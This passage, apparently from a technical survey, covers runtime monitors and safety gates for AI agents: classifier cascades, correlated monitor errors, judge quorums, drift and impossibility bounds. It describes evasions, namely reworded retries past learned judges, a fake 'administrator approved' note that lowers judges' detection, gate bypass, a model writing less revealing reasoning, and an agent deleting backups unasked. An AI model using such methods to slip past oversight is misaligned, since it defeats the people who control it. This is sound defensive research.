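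Other obligations depend on what a text means. In one simulated mission, an agent obtains protected medical status for an aircraft, plans a route across a front line, and changes the cargo list. The cargo field still reads "cargo", but the free-text description mentions ammunition. Crossing the line would then misuse the medical emblem. Detecting this requires a temporal monitor that records the protected status, a spatial monitor that tracks the route, and a language monitor that interprets the description.

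In simulations of three domains, all three monitors together stopped every attack without a false alarm, while any one or two of them let a substantial share through. The team designed both the scenarios and the rules, so the result shows that the combination can work, but not how often it would in practice. The language monitor also reintroduces the labelling problem. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues therefore let monitors give uncertain verdicts, so that a guess never counts as a proven violation. A cautious operator can still choose to block on an uncertain verdict.

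About 29 per cent of the STAC cases also involve harm in the content of a text, such as an abusive message. A rule about the order of calls can require approval before the agent sends a message, but it can't detect whether the message is abusive.

### Learning a model of the agent

The monitors described so far check what the agent has done or is about to do. Others use a statistical model of the agent's behaviour to estimate what it will do later. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) learns such a model while the agent runs. A developer defines a small set of states, which for an agent that repairs software include "understand the bug", "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". AgentGuard counts how often each action leads from one state to another and turns the counts into probabilities. A model checker then repeatedly computes figures such as the chance of a successful repair or the expected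 number of steps to finish.

AgentGuard's model is a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choices from their chance outcomes. The "maximum probability of success" assumes that the agent makes the best choice in every state, so the real agent may do worse. AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and Koohestani gives no measurements of how accurate its predictions are.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns a Markov chain from recorded runs before deployment and doesn't update it afterwards. A Markov chain contains only states and the probabilities of moving between them. Suppose a household robot must not leave the kitchen while the stove is on. In the recorded runs, whenever the robot was in the kitchen with the stove on, it next switched the stove off in 70 per cent of cases, stayed in 20 per cent and left in 10 per cent. The chance that it leaves before switching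 off the stove is 0.1/(0.7 + 0.1), or 12.5 per cent. If the operator requires a 90 per cent chance of staying safe, the monitor intervenes while the robot is still in the kitchen.

In tests with a simulated household agent, the usual intervention was to add a warning to the agent's instructions. This reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37 per cent, and the agent completed 80.4 per cent as many tasks as without the monitor. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60 per cent, but the agent completed fewer tasks than with the warning. In seven scenarios with a simulated self-driving car, which did not use a language model, the monitor warned before every violation. At the least strict threshold it raised no false alarms, but the average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds, and 0.01 seconds is too short for any fallback.

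The probabilities in both systems depend on several things that the monitor can't check for itself:

- The states must contain whatever matters for the future. A Markov model treats all visits to a state alike. If the robot is much more likely to leave the kitchen after the doorbell rings, and the states don't include the doorbell, the estimate will be too low when the bell has rung and too high otherwise.
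- There must be enough data. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues give a bound on how far the learned probability can lie from the true one, but they used only 30 runs per driving scenario, far fewer than the bound requires. The number it requires grows with the square of a factor that was between about 10 million and 100 million for driving. Even a simple gap is likely with 30 runs, since behaviour that occurs in 1 run in 100 has a 74 per cent chance of not appearing in any of them.
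- The agent must go on behaving as it did in the recorded runs. An update to the language model can change its behaviour overnight, and ProbGuard's model would stay the same. AgentGuard's would adapt, but if it gives all observations equal weight, a long record slows it down, just as it slows monitors that average errors over a whole deployment.

The monitor's interventions also change the agent's behaviour. A model that ProbGuard learned from unmonitored runs describes what the agent would do without warnings, so it can't provide the probability that the agent stays safe after a warning. Estimating that probability requires new runs with the monitor switched on.

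## Learned monitors in sequence: fast screening, slower review

The learned models that judge a situation best tend to be slow and expensive. A large language model may need several seconds to work out whether a scene is dangerous, and having one reread every conversation with a popular chatbot would cost a lot. Designers therefore use a faster, cheaper learned monitor to check everything and call the slower one only when something looks wrong. No stage of such a monitor comes with a proof that its judgements are right.

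### A drone that keeps its options open

A delivery drone about to land on a burning roof may have its height, speed and position all within limits, so a monitor that checks only these numbers would let it land. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system for dangers like this one, which depend on what the scene means.

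An object detector first turns the camera image into a short description. A small language model converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The fast monitor compares this embedding with those from earlier, uneventful flights and flags an anomaly if none is similar enough. Sinha and colleagues set the threshold so that 95 per cent of normal observations pass, which means about one in twenty causes a false alarm. This is tolerable because an alarm only triggers the slow monitor. The fast monitor runs 20 times a second on a computer small enough for a drone.

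The slow monitor is a larger language model. It reads the description and either lets the drone continue or picks a prepared recovery, such as landing in a nearby field. The drone keeps moving while the model runs, so a planner has to keep the recoveries possible. The planner computes a path to each recovery area and makes all the paths share their first stretch, which lasts as long as the model may need to answer. After an alarm, the drone usually has to slow down to keep every available recovery within reach.

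Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone will reach whichever recovery area the language model picks, within a fixed number of steps. The proof assumes that a recovery path exists at the start and that the model's answer always arrives in time, which is similar to the timing condition for a slow certificate checker. The theorem covers only the drone's motion, so it holds even if the fast monitor misses the fire or the slow one picks the wrong field.

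In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the chosen area every time. A planner that prepared recoveries but ignored the waiting time succeeded in 23 per cent, and one that started planning only after the danger was known succeeded in 15 per cent. The simulation allowed the language model 1.5 seconds to respond. On the drone's own hardware, with the models running remotely, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average to reason through a scene and GPT-4 took 18.9. At its average simulated speed of 2.5 metres per second, the drone would fly about 4 metres in 1.5 seconds and 47 metres while waiting for GPT-4. Newer models may respond faster, but the theorem requires an upper limit on the waiting time, which a wireless connection can't guarantee.

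The accuracy figures for the two monitors come from separate tests. In simulated driving, the best text-based fast monitor, given correct lists of the objects in view, found 95 per cent of anomalies and flagged 5 per cent of normal scenes. GPT-4, asked directly, found 74 per cent of anomalies and flagged 19 per cent of normal scenes. Sinha and colleagues tested the slow monitor on written descriptions of scenes from an air taxi's flights. GPT-4, reasoning step by step, ordered a recovery in 89 per cent of scenes with dangerous anomalies and 10 per cent of those with harmless ones. If both results held for one machine, the two monitors together would respond to about 85 per cent of dangerous anomalies.

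### What a second monitor does to the error rates

That last figure is a product because both monitors in a sequence have to detect the violation. Suppose the first monitor detects 95 per cent of violations (its recall) and has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and the second has the same recall and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. If their errors are independent, the sequence has a recall of 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 per cent, and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1 per cent.

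An operator could instead run the two monitors in parallel and let either raise the alarm. The system then misses a violation only if both monitors do, which happens for 0.25 per cent of violations, but the false alarm rate rises to 6.9 per cent. The table applies these rates to a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful.

| Arrangement | Harmful conversations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
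| First monitor alone | 95 | about 50,000 |
| In sequence | about 90 | about 1,000 |
| In parallel | almost 100 | about 69,000 |

When harm is this rare, a company that blocks answers automatically will find the parallel arrangement hard to tolerate, since even the sequence blocks eleven harmless conversations for every harmful one. The sequence misses five more harmful conversations than the parallel arrangement does, and improving the second monitor cannot recover any conversation that the first one didn't pass on.

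The calculation also needs the second monitor's error rates on the cases it receives, which are harder than average because the first monitor has flagged them as suspicious. Sinha and colleagues' test of GPT-4 on harmless anomalies gives a suitable false-alarm rate. A rate measured on ordinary scenes would have been too low.

### How AI companies screen conversations

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a sequence of learned monitors to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the version built for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, the numbers the model produces anyway while writing its answer. The second is a separate classifier built from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. When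 the probe's score passes a threshold, the classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55 per cent and the classifier's at 45 per cent. A low score from the classifier can therefore outweigh a probe score that is only slightly above the threshold.

The probe has to judge an answer before it is finished, but its training labels describe whole exchanges. Suppose two conversations open identically and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50 per cent estimate throughout the shared opening, even though that opening is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues changed the training to penalise the probe hardly at all for rating such an opening as harmless, and heavily for a confident alarm in an exchange that stays harmless. They also average its scores over 16 tokens, or word fragments, so that a single spike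 doesn't stop an answer.

In a comparison of four systems, paid testers tried to extract dangerous answers from each one. A "serious failure" is an attack that worked on more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Computing cost | Real traffic refused | Serious failures per million test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
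| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Most of the saving is easy to reproduce. In the third system, the small classifier uses a third as much compute as the larger one and passes on about 10 per cent of traffic, so the pair uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the larger one on everything. Replacing the small classifier with the probe, which uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5 per cent of traffic, lowers that figure to 0.055, an eightfold reduction, as the table shows.

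The refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic between December 2025 and January 2026. It is an upper limit on the false alarm rate, since some of the flagged requests may have been dangerous. At most one request in 2,000 was a false alarm, and the second stage cleared about 109 of every 110 exchanges it received.

Recall is harder to estimate because the last column depends on the testers' skill and persistence, and the counts are small. Testers found one serious failure of the newest system in 198,000 attempts and 13 of the oldest in 695,000. If the newest system were no better than the oldest, 198,000 attempts would produce one failure or none about 12 per cent of the time. The newest system is therefore probably more robust than the oldest, but this is less certain than the fall in cost, which is well established.

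*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), about Google's models, describes a variant with two thresholds on the probe's score. The probe alone decides clear cases, and a language model reviews those that fall between the thresholds. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more cases to the language model, which takes more compute.

The GPT-5 system card, the safety report OpenAI published with that model in August 2025, describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier checks only whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model decides whether the answer would give dangerous help. OpenAI divides the work this way because the reasoning model takes too much time and computing power to read everything, according to its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*. By March 2026, when it released GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI had extended the design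 to cybersecurity.

The GPT-5 card is unusual in publishing recall figures:

| Stage | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor, on difficult cases | 83.8% | 64.7% |

Multiplying the two recalls gives a combined recall of about 80 per cent. This is probably lower than the recall in ordinary use, because the difficult cases included attacks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed.

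The false-alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless cases the monitor flagged, depends on the mix of cases in the test, so it can't be calculated from these figures alone. At 64.7 per cent precision, about 35 of every 100 alarms were false. The monitor would have flagged 46 per cent of the harmless cases if half the test cases were harmful, but 5 per cent if a tenth were. OpenAI says it favoured high recall over precision and accepts that the system will sometimes block safe uses.

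OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several topic classifiers that run in parallel, any of which can send a conversation to the reasoning monitor. Two independent classifiers, each with a recall of 96 per cent, would together reach 99.84 per cent. But if the reasoning monitor still detected 83.8 per cent of what it received, the whole system's recall would rise only from about 80 to 84 per cent. Any substantial further gain would have to come from a better reasoning monitor.

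For higher-risk uses, activation classifiers also monitor Astra while it writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer until a second check finishes. AESOP needs its planner because a drone in flight can't pause like this.

Another of Astra's monitors checks whether the agent is acting outside its user's instructions, for example by deleting data nobody asked it to delete. It reads the agent's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting), and can pause or end the session. But it runs alongside the agent, so the data may be deleted before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI acknowledges this delay and that the monitor may miss misbehaviour altogether.

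### Monitors that miss the same things

The figures for combined monitors so far assume independent errors. If two monitors each miss a share *p* of violations and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss the same violation with probability

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

If two monitors each miss *p* = 10 per cent of violations and their misses have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, then 1 + 2.7 = 3.7 per cent of violations get past both, compared with 1 per cent if the misses were independent. The same correlation raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the monitors are better. If each misses only 1 per cent, about 31 in 10,000 violations get past both, compared with 1 in 10,000 under independence.

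When monitors run in sequence, correlated misses help a little, because the second monitor misses fewer of the violations that the first one caught. Correlated false alarms, however, make the sequence less accurate. With the earlier false-alarm rates of 5 and 2 per cent, a correlation of 0.3 raises the sequence's rate from 0.1 to about 1 per cent. An operator who assumed the monitors' errors were independent would face about ten times as many false alarms as planned.

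The classic evidence against assuming independence comes from an experiment with ordinary software, which John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million test cases. Each program was very reliable individually. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight did in two cases, far more than would be expected if the programs failed independently. Different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

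Language models share much of their training text as well as a specification. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of exam-style questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that language models acting as judges give higher scores to models that make mistakes similar to their own. Answering exam questions is different from detecting violations, so neither result gives a value of ρ for a real pair of monitors, but they make zero a poor guess.

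Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, conclude that a learned judge should never make the final decision on a dangerous action, because it often misses the same problems as the model it checks. In their company's system, learned models make proposals, fixed rules can veto them, and a validated physical simulation decides. This works for aircraft and satellites, but nobody has a validated simulation of whether a paragraph would help someone build a weapon. Companies that screen text therefore have to rely on learned judges that differ as much as possible.

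Monitors can differ by reading different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly pairs of monitors ranked attack attempts by suspicion. The probe, which reads activations, and the Haiku classifier, which reads text, ranked the attempts less similarly than two text classifiers did. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers, although the second text classifier was far more expensive to run than the probe. But the probe was trained on labels from another Anthropic classifier. If that classifier consistently mislabelled some kinds of request, the probe may well have learned the same mistakes.

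OpenAI instead trains Astra's refusals of dangerous biology requests separately from the classifiers that monitor it, with the stated aim of making the safeguards less correlated. The GPT-5 card describes a small test of whether a monitor catches harmful answers that the model's own training fails to prevent. Outside testers had obtained harmful answers from GPT-5 with six types of attack, and OpenAI examined ten examples of each. The monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60, and the other two turned out not to be harmful. This is encouraging, but examples of the same type probably succeed or fail together, so the test is closer to six independent observations than to 60. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found one attack that evaded every layer.

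### Quorums of different judges

If one judge is unreliable, an operator can ask several. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes this for agents that manage cloud systems. In one example, an agent has to free up disk space and finds a folder called "/backups/active/". It takes "active" to mean backups still in progress and deletes the folder, which held the only usable restore points. The agent has permission to delete files and the command is well formed, so no conventional check would stop it.

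Under their scheme, the agent can't run the command itself. It submits a proposal with a record of what it observed and why it wants to act, and then:

1. The system selects a panel of judges from different model families, each with its own role, such as security auditor or database administrator.
2. Each judge receives the proposal, the record and a read-only extract of the system's actual state, and votes for or against.
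3. The system weights the votes by each judge's authority and by a reliability score based largely on its past performance. A judge's own statement of confidence doesn't count as that score.
4. Riskier proposals need a larger majority, and judges in certain roles can veto.
5. A gate checks the signatures on the votes and carries out the change only if the panel has approved it.

On 500 test scenarios, leaving out the ambiguous ones, a single judge approved 18.5 per cent of unsafe proposals and the panel approved 0.3 per cent. The panel typically took between 1.5 and 4 seconds, depending on the risk.

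The improvement is remarkably large. If two judges each approve 18.5 per cent of unsafe proposals and both must agree, they would let through 3.4 per cent if their errors were independent and 8 per cent if their errors had a correlation of 0.3. Three independent judges would still let through 0.6 per cent. The panel must therefore have had nearly independent errors, much better judges than the single one, or very effective vetoes. The sample is also small. With at most 500 scenarios, 0.3 per cent is one or two approvals, unless the team ran the scenarios repeatedly. He and Yu wrote the paper for their own company's platform, so a replication by someone else would be very useful.

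He and Yu's system doesn't assume that judges err independently, but estimates how correlated each pair's errors are from past cases with known answers. If two judges belong to the same model family and there is no better evidence, it treats their errors as highly or even perfectly correlated. Good estimates need many cases. Among 100 unsafe proposals, two judges that each miss 10 per cent would both miss about one if their errors were independent and about four if the correlation were 0.3, and chance could easily produce a difference that small.

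Using different models also doesn't protect against errors in an input they share, such as a faulty sensor's report that a disk is nearly full. Giving each model a veto increases false alarms. If each of five judges wrongly vetoes 3 per cent of safe proposals, independently of the others, the panel will reject about 14 per cent of them.

### Classifiers that go stale

A monitor's recall can fall after it is tested, because the messages it screens change. People who write abusive messages invent new code words, for example, and a classifier trained on last year's messages may not recognise them. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on one collection of toxic comments and tested it on another, which its creators had written partly to expose the weaknesses of such classifiers. The classifier found 71.1 per cent of the toxic comments. On a different collection, where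 it was trained on earlier comments and tested on later ones, it found 84.5 per cent.

Xin and colleagues track several warning signs and update the classifier when any one passes its threshold. The signs include changes in the general wording of comments, the share of attacks on people's identity, the classifier's uncertainty and how often it misses toxic comments. Tracking general wording alone isn't enough, because a new insult aimed at one group hardly changes the statistics of millions of comments.

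Of the recent examples selected for the update, 60 per cent are toxic comments the classifier is likely to miss, including a share reserved for attacks on identity. Another 25 per cent are harmless comments it is likely to flag, included to limit false alarms, and the rest are borderline. After the update, recall rose from 71.1 to 85.2 per cent on the first test, where about one toxic comment in seven still got through, and from 84.5 to 87.8 per cent on the second. Both experiments had correct labels for every comment. Xin and colleagues suggest that a live system could use delayed human reviews instead.

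A monitor can become less reliable when the company replaces the model it supervises, even if what users write stays the same. This is clearest for probes and activation classifiers. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each one. Monitors that read text can be reused with a new model, and their old test results may be reused too. For example, the recall figures in the GPT-5 card come from tests for ChatGPT agent, an earlier product. OpenAI did no further testing of the monitors for GPT-5 because the monitors were the same. But a new model may phrase dangerous help differently, in which case the old figures no longer show how much the monitor will miss.

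OpenAI ran new tests for Astra and found that the reasoning monitor performed about as well as it had with GPT-5.5. But Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write incriminating things in its chain of thought, and better at controlling what it writes there. An unchanged monitor that relies on those passages therefore has less evidence to use. OpenAI also found that Astra behaved better overall, so fewer alarms could mean that it misbehaves less, that its misbehaviour is harder to see, or both.

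Some failures of this kind are easy to spot. Sinha and colleagues tested a fast monitor that compared camera images directly, without descriptions. It flagged 5 per cent of normal scenes when its reference images came from the routes being driven, but 57 per cent when they came only from other routes, because unfamiliar streets looked like anomalies. An operator would notice that within minutes, since the slow monitor would have more than ten times as many normal scenes to review.

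A fall in the first monitor's recall is much harder to notice. If it drops from 95 to 71 per cent and the second monitor's recall stays at 95, the sequence's recall drops from 90 to about 67 per cent. The second monitor can't flag the extra misses because it never receives them, and the falling number of referrals looks like an improvement. The operator can check by having people read a random sample of the conversations that the first monitor let through. But if one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and the first monitor misses 29 per cent of those, reviewers would have to read about 34,000 conversations, on average, to find one miss.

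## Retries, hidden states and undetectable drift: limits on any monitor

The Simplex proof assumes nothing about the agent, so engineers can retrain or replace the agent without redoing the proof. But the proof does assume that the gate judges every command correctly, and a gate that relies on a statistical test or a learned judge will sometimes be wrong. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie et al., 2026) shows when a fallible gate can still give a guarantee that holds for every possible agent.

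### How retries multiply errors

For example, suppose a drone is hovering in a courtyard with obstacles too close on every side for it to move safely. The agent proposes a direction, and the gate checks it with one noisy reading from a distance sensor on that side. This check wrongly allows 5 per cent of dangerous moves. After each refusal, the agent proposes another direction, and the drone makes the first move that passes.

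If the sensors' errors are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous move passes in *k* tries is 1 − 0.95^*k*, which is 40 per cent after 10 tries and 92 per cent after 50. This can happen even if the agent isn't hostile, because retrying after a refusal is a normal way to run a learned agent. AGENT-C, for example, has the language model generate another tool call whenever it discards one. Rewording a forbidden call doesn't get it past AGENT-C's solver, which always gives the same answer for the same facts, but it could get the call past a learned judge that errs on one wording in twenty.

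How much retries raise the risk depends on how the errors are related. If the check errs either on every direction at once or on none, the risk stays at 5 per cent. At the other extreme, the errors never coincide, so their probabilities add up to 50 per cent after 10 tries and 100 per cent after 20. An operator who knows only the 5 per cent figure therefore can't tell how safe the drone is.

Developers face the same problem when they test successive versions of an agent and keep whichever passes. In an example from *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), a test accepts a bad version a quarter of the time, so three independent chances give about a 58 per cent probability of at least one false acceptance. Repeating the test on each version and taking a majority vote can reduce this risk. If a single test accepts a bad version at most a third of the time and repeated tests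 err independently, 137 tests per version keep the chance of any false acceptance among 100 versions below 5 per cent. Repetition doesn't help with a flaw that the test always misses, because every repeat makes the same error.

### Certifying a whole set of actions

As a remedy, Wan and colleagues propose changing what the gate certifies. Before checking any proposal, the gate computes the full set of actions it would accept in the current situation. If the agent proposes an action in the set, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

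An action is viable if it keeps the system within its specification and leaves the fallback able to take over. The delivery drone's gate checked this condition. The gate is "setwise sound" at a level of 5 per cent if the chance that its set contains any non-viable action is at most 5 per cent.

The main theorem states that, for the worst possible agent, the chance of carrying out a non-viable action equals the chance that the set contains one. The proof has two short steps:

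1. Every proposal that the system carries out comes from the set. If one of them was non-viable, the set contained a non-viable action.
2. Now take an agent that knows the true state and the gate's set. Whenever the set contains a non-viable action, this agent proposes it. No lower figure can therefore hold for every agent.

In the courtyard example, a gate checks 50 directions separately, each with a 5 per cent error rate, and the set it approves contains at least one dangerous direction 92 per cent of the time. The 5 per cent rate is correct for each direction, but it doesn't measure the chance of an error anywhere in the set.

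Some of the gates described earlier already certify sets. The drone's barrier certificate gives a single formula for all permitted braking strengths. Wan and colleagues obtain both this kind of filter and the original Simplex design as special cases in which the gate knows the state exactly. A rule such as "delete only files on the approved list" also fixes a set before the agent proposes anything. A learned judge that reads proposals one by one usually comes with an error rate per proposal, but nobody knows how often the set of all proposals it would accept contains a dangerous one.

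The guarantee is deliberately pessimistic. A set with one bad action among thousands counts as a failure, even though an ordinary agent might never propose that action. An action without a certificate may also turn out to be harmless. Wan and colleagues therefore say that setwise soundness is necessary for limiting non-viable actions under every agent, but not that it is necessary for safety.

### Nothing may go around the gate

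Like Gu and Zhu's proof for software agents, the theorem assumes that the agent can reach the motors or tools only through the gate. If an agent can bypass the gate on 1 per cent of steps, the theorem puts no limit on what the agent does on those steps.

The gate must also not let anything the agent says enlarge the certified set. The gate can safely narrow that set to the actions the agent suggests. But if it skips its check whenever the agent reports high confidence, an agent can avoid every check by always reporting high confidence.

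Learned judges are vulnerable because they read text that an agent or an attacker may have written. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) added a 16-token note to 35 otherwise unchanged harmful requests, claiming that an administrator had already approved them. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the eleven judges tested.

### Adding up the risk

A gate rarely knows the exact state of the world. Wan and colleagues have it maintain a region that should contain the true state, and admit only actions that are viable in every state in that region. The probability that the system violates its specification during a run of *T* steps is then at most

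Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_*T*) + η.

- Γ is the chance that the true state lies outside the region at any time during the run.
- ε*ₜ* is the chance that, at step *t*, the gate's calculation admits an action that is not viable throughout the region.
- η is the chance that the engineers' design-time argument fails, for example because the fallback doesn't keep the system safe after all.

A violation requires at least one of these failures, so its probability is at most the sum of their individual probabilities.

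The middle term can make the bound much looser. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps, with Γ at 1 per cent and η at 0.1 per cent. If the gate judges actions by random simulation and has a 0.01 per cent probability of error per step, the errors add 10 percentage points and the total is 11.1 per cent. If a fixed procedure computes the set and engineers have proved it correct, every ε is zero and the total is 1.1 per cent. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend using statistics only to estimate the state and making the admission step deterministic.

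Keeping Γ small is hard because the region must hold for all the variables at once. With 13 variables and an independent 95 per cent interval for each, the chance that all 13 are right is only 51 per cent. A standard correction widens each interval from 1.96 to 2.89 standard errors. The region must also stay valid throughout the run and under any agent. Measurements from one agent's runs don't establish that, because another agent may take the machine into different situations.

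The gate itself can change what the agent does. In one of Ray's experiments, an agent ran 389 tasks with and without a gate based on a small language model. Attacks succeeded on 29 tasks only when the gate was off, and on 22 tasks only when it was on. Ray takes this as proof that blocking alters the agent's later proposals, so error rates from ungated runs may not apply once the gate is in place.

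The theorem assumes that someone has worked out which actions are viable in each state. Language-model agents usually lack the model this requires, so for them the guarantee can cover only the rules that engineers have stated exactly.

### States that look alike

A second theorem limits every gate that has to act on incomplete observations. Take an air taxi above a landing pad that may be clear or may have a person in a grey coat standing on grey concrete. Landing is viable only if the pad is clear. Let

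- α be the gate's error rate when the person is there, meaning the chance that its set contains a non-viable action;
- β be the chance that it refuses to land when the pad is clear;
- δ be the distinguishability of the two states, defined as the largest difference between them in the probability of any pattern of observations. It is 0 if the observations are equally likely in both states and 1 if no observation can occur in both.

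Wan and colleagues prove that α + β + δ ≥ 1.

Suppose the distinguishability is 0.2 and the gate refuses 10 per cent of landings on a clear pad, permitting the other 90 per cent. The observations that lead it to permit a landing can be at most 20 percentage points less likely when the person is there, so it permits at least 70 per cent of landings on an occupied pad. To reduce that to 1 per cent, it would have to refuse at least 79 per cent of landings on a clear pad.

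This argument is essentially the whole proof, and it doesn't depend on how the gate works, so a larger network or a better decision rule can't beat the bound with the same observations. The bound is the quantitative counterpart of the observability condition for supervisors, which rules out specifications that require different decisions after histories that look the same.

In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) tests how close language models come to such a limit. A monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on compliant and on violating cases, can't exceed ½ + δ/2, where δ is the distinguishability. This is the same inequality rearranged. When δ is 0.2, the limit is 60 per cent.

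The monitors had to decide whether an assistant had given a customer's own data or leaked someone else's. In one version, the two values were equally plausible and δ was 0. Nine language models scored about 50 per cent, the best any monitor could do. In another version, the leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood group given as a delivery address, and δ was 1. A 20-line program scored 100 per cent, but the models averaged 60.9 per cent. Telling them to check whether the value was of the right kind raised the average for seven of them from 58.9 to 83.8 per cent. Much of what these monitors missed was therefore avoidable, and an operator should measure a monitor's accuracy instead of assuming that it reaches the theoretical limit.

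When δ was 0, only new evidence could help. A leak is a difference between runs, as Schneider's work on enforceable policies implied, so Xu repeated the same request with the other customer's data changed. Models that received both answers and a rule for comparing them reached 90.0 per cent, while those that had to reason about a hypothetical second run stayed at 50.4 per cent.

The comparison rule also affects which leaks are missed. When models compared only the requested item, they detected 99.7 per cent of leaks in that item but 1.4 per cent of leaks elsewhere in the answer. When they compared everything, they detected 90.4 per cent of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7 per cent of clean answers, because a language model rarely words an answer the same way twice. Many actions can't be run twice for comparison. An air taxi, for example, can't make a trial landing to find out whether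 the pad is clear.

Longer observation helps only if each observation carries some information about the difference. *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* (2026), a companion to Wan and colleagues' paper, points out that even informative observations may never settle whether a requirement is met. For example, a drone might be allowed to take off only if its parcel and the ice on its rotors together weigh less than some limit. A scale weighs the parcel, but no sensor measures the ice. Repeated weighing makes it easier to tell a light parcel from a heavy one, but it can't certify that the total is under the limit.

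### Acting without resolving the ambiguity

The bound doesn't rule out safe operation. Wan and colleagues describe three ways to avoid having to tell the two states apart:

- Engineers can exclude the dangerous state in advance. If a locked fence keeps everyone off the pad, the gate no longer has to detect people.
- The gate can admit only actions that are viable in both states. Hovering at a safe height is viable whether or not someone is on the pad.
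- If no proposed action is viable in both, for example because the battery is too low to go on hovering, the fallback takes over. It might fly the aircraft to a reserved emergency site, and it needs its own proof of safety in both states.

This list is complete only for operators who require worst-case safety. An operator who accepts a limited risk can also allow actions that are probably safe.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) applies the second approach to an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The network outputs a set of possible positions, calibrated to include the true one with a chosen probability. The gate permits a turn only if it is acceptable from every position in the set. If the set includes both the far left and the far right of the taxiway, the gate might reject both turns. If no action is permitted,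 which the paper calls being stuck, the aircraft has to stop or return to manual control.

The calibration is valid if new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images. But the gate influences where the aircraft goes, and therefore which images it receives. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) deals with this by measuring the network's error rates separately for each true position, so they remain valid even if the aircraft visits one position more often. Fog could still invalidate them if it pushed the error rates outside the measured intervals. The version of the gate with a proven guarantee was too slow for the paper's largest models, and a faster version based on sampling lacks that guarantee.

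### Drift that leaves no trace in the record

In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about drift. They say an AI system has drifted when the goal it is in effect pursuing has departed from the one its principal set. The system's internal record contains every input, state, output and log that it can read.

In their example, a coding agent has to update service A, which it reaches through an alias, a name that another system translates into an address. The alias leads to service A in one run and to service B in the other, but the agent receives the same responses in both. The two records are therefore identical, although only the first run updates the right service. A monitor that reads only the record must give the same verdict on both runs, so it is wrong about one of them.

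Adding monitors that read the same record doesn't help, because each gives the same verdict on both runs. The same is true of a monitor that reviews the others' verdicts, or a vote among a hundred monitors. If the monitors make random choices, the probability of an alarm is still the same in both runs. Monitors from different companies may have largely independent errors elsewhere, but none of them can distinguish these two runs. Ray proves a statistical version of this limit for gates, showing that no rule or ensemble can achieve a better trade-off between misses and false alarms than the best single rule using the same information.

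The monitor needs evidence from outside the record, such as an authenticated identity for the service that received the update. According to Li and colleagues, added information is enough if and only if any two possible runs with the same record and the same added information also agree on whether drift has occurred.

Fabricated citations are a common example. Li and colleagues cite an audit which found that, early in 2026, about one biomedical paper in 277 cited a work that does not exist. Even a careful reader can't tell from the paper alone that a reference with plausible authors, journal and year is invented, but a literature search shows within seconds whether the work exists.

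The argument is nearly trivial mathematically, and it applies to a particular system only if such a pair of runs can occur there. Li and colleagues accept that this has to be shown case by case. The argument would fail for the coding agent if the service returned a signed identity and the record included it. The proof also doesn't require a human, since a sensor or a database lookup can supply outside evidence. Li and colleagues conclude that human judgment is indispensable from a separate premise, that only people or institutions have the authority to set and change the goal.

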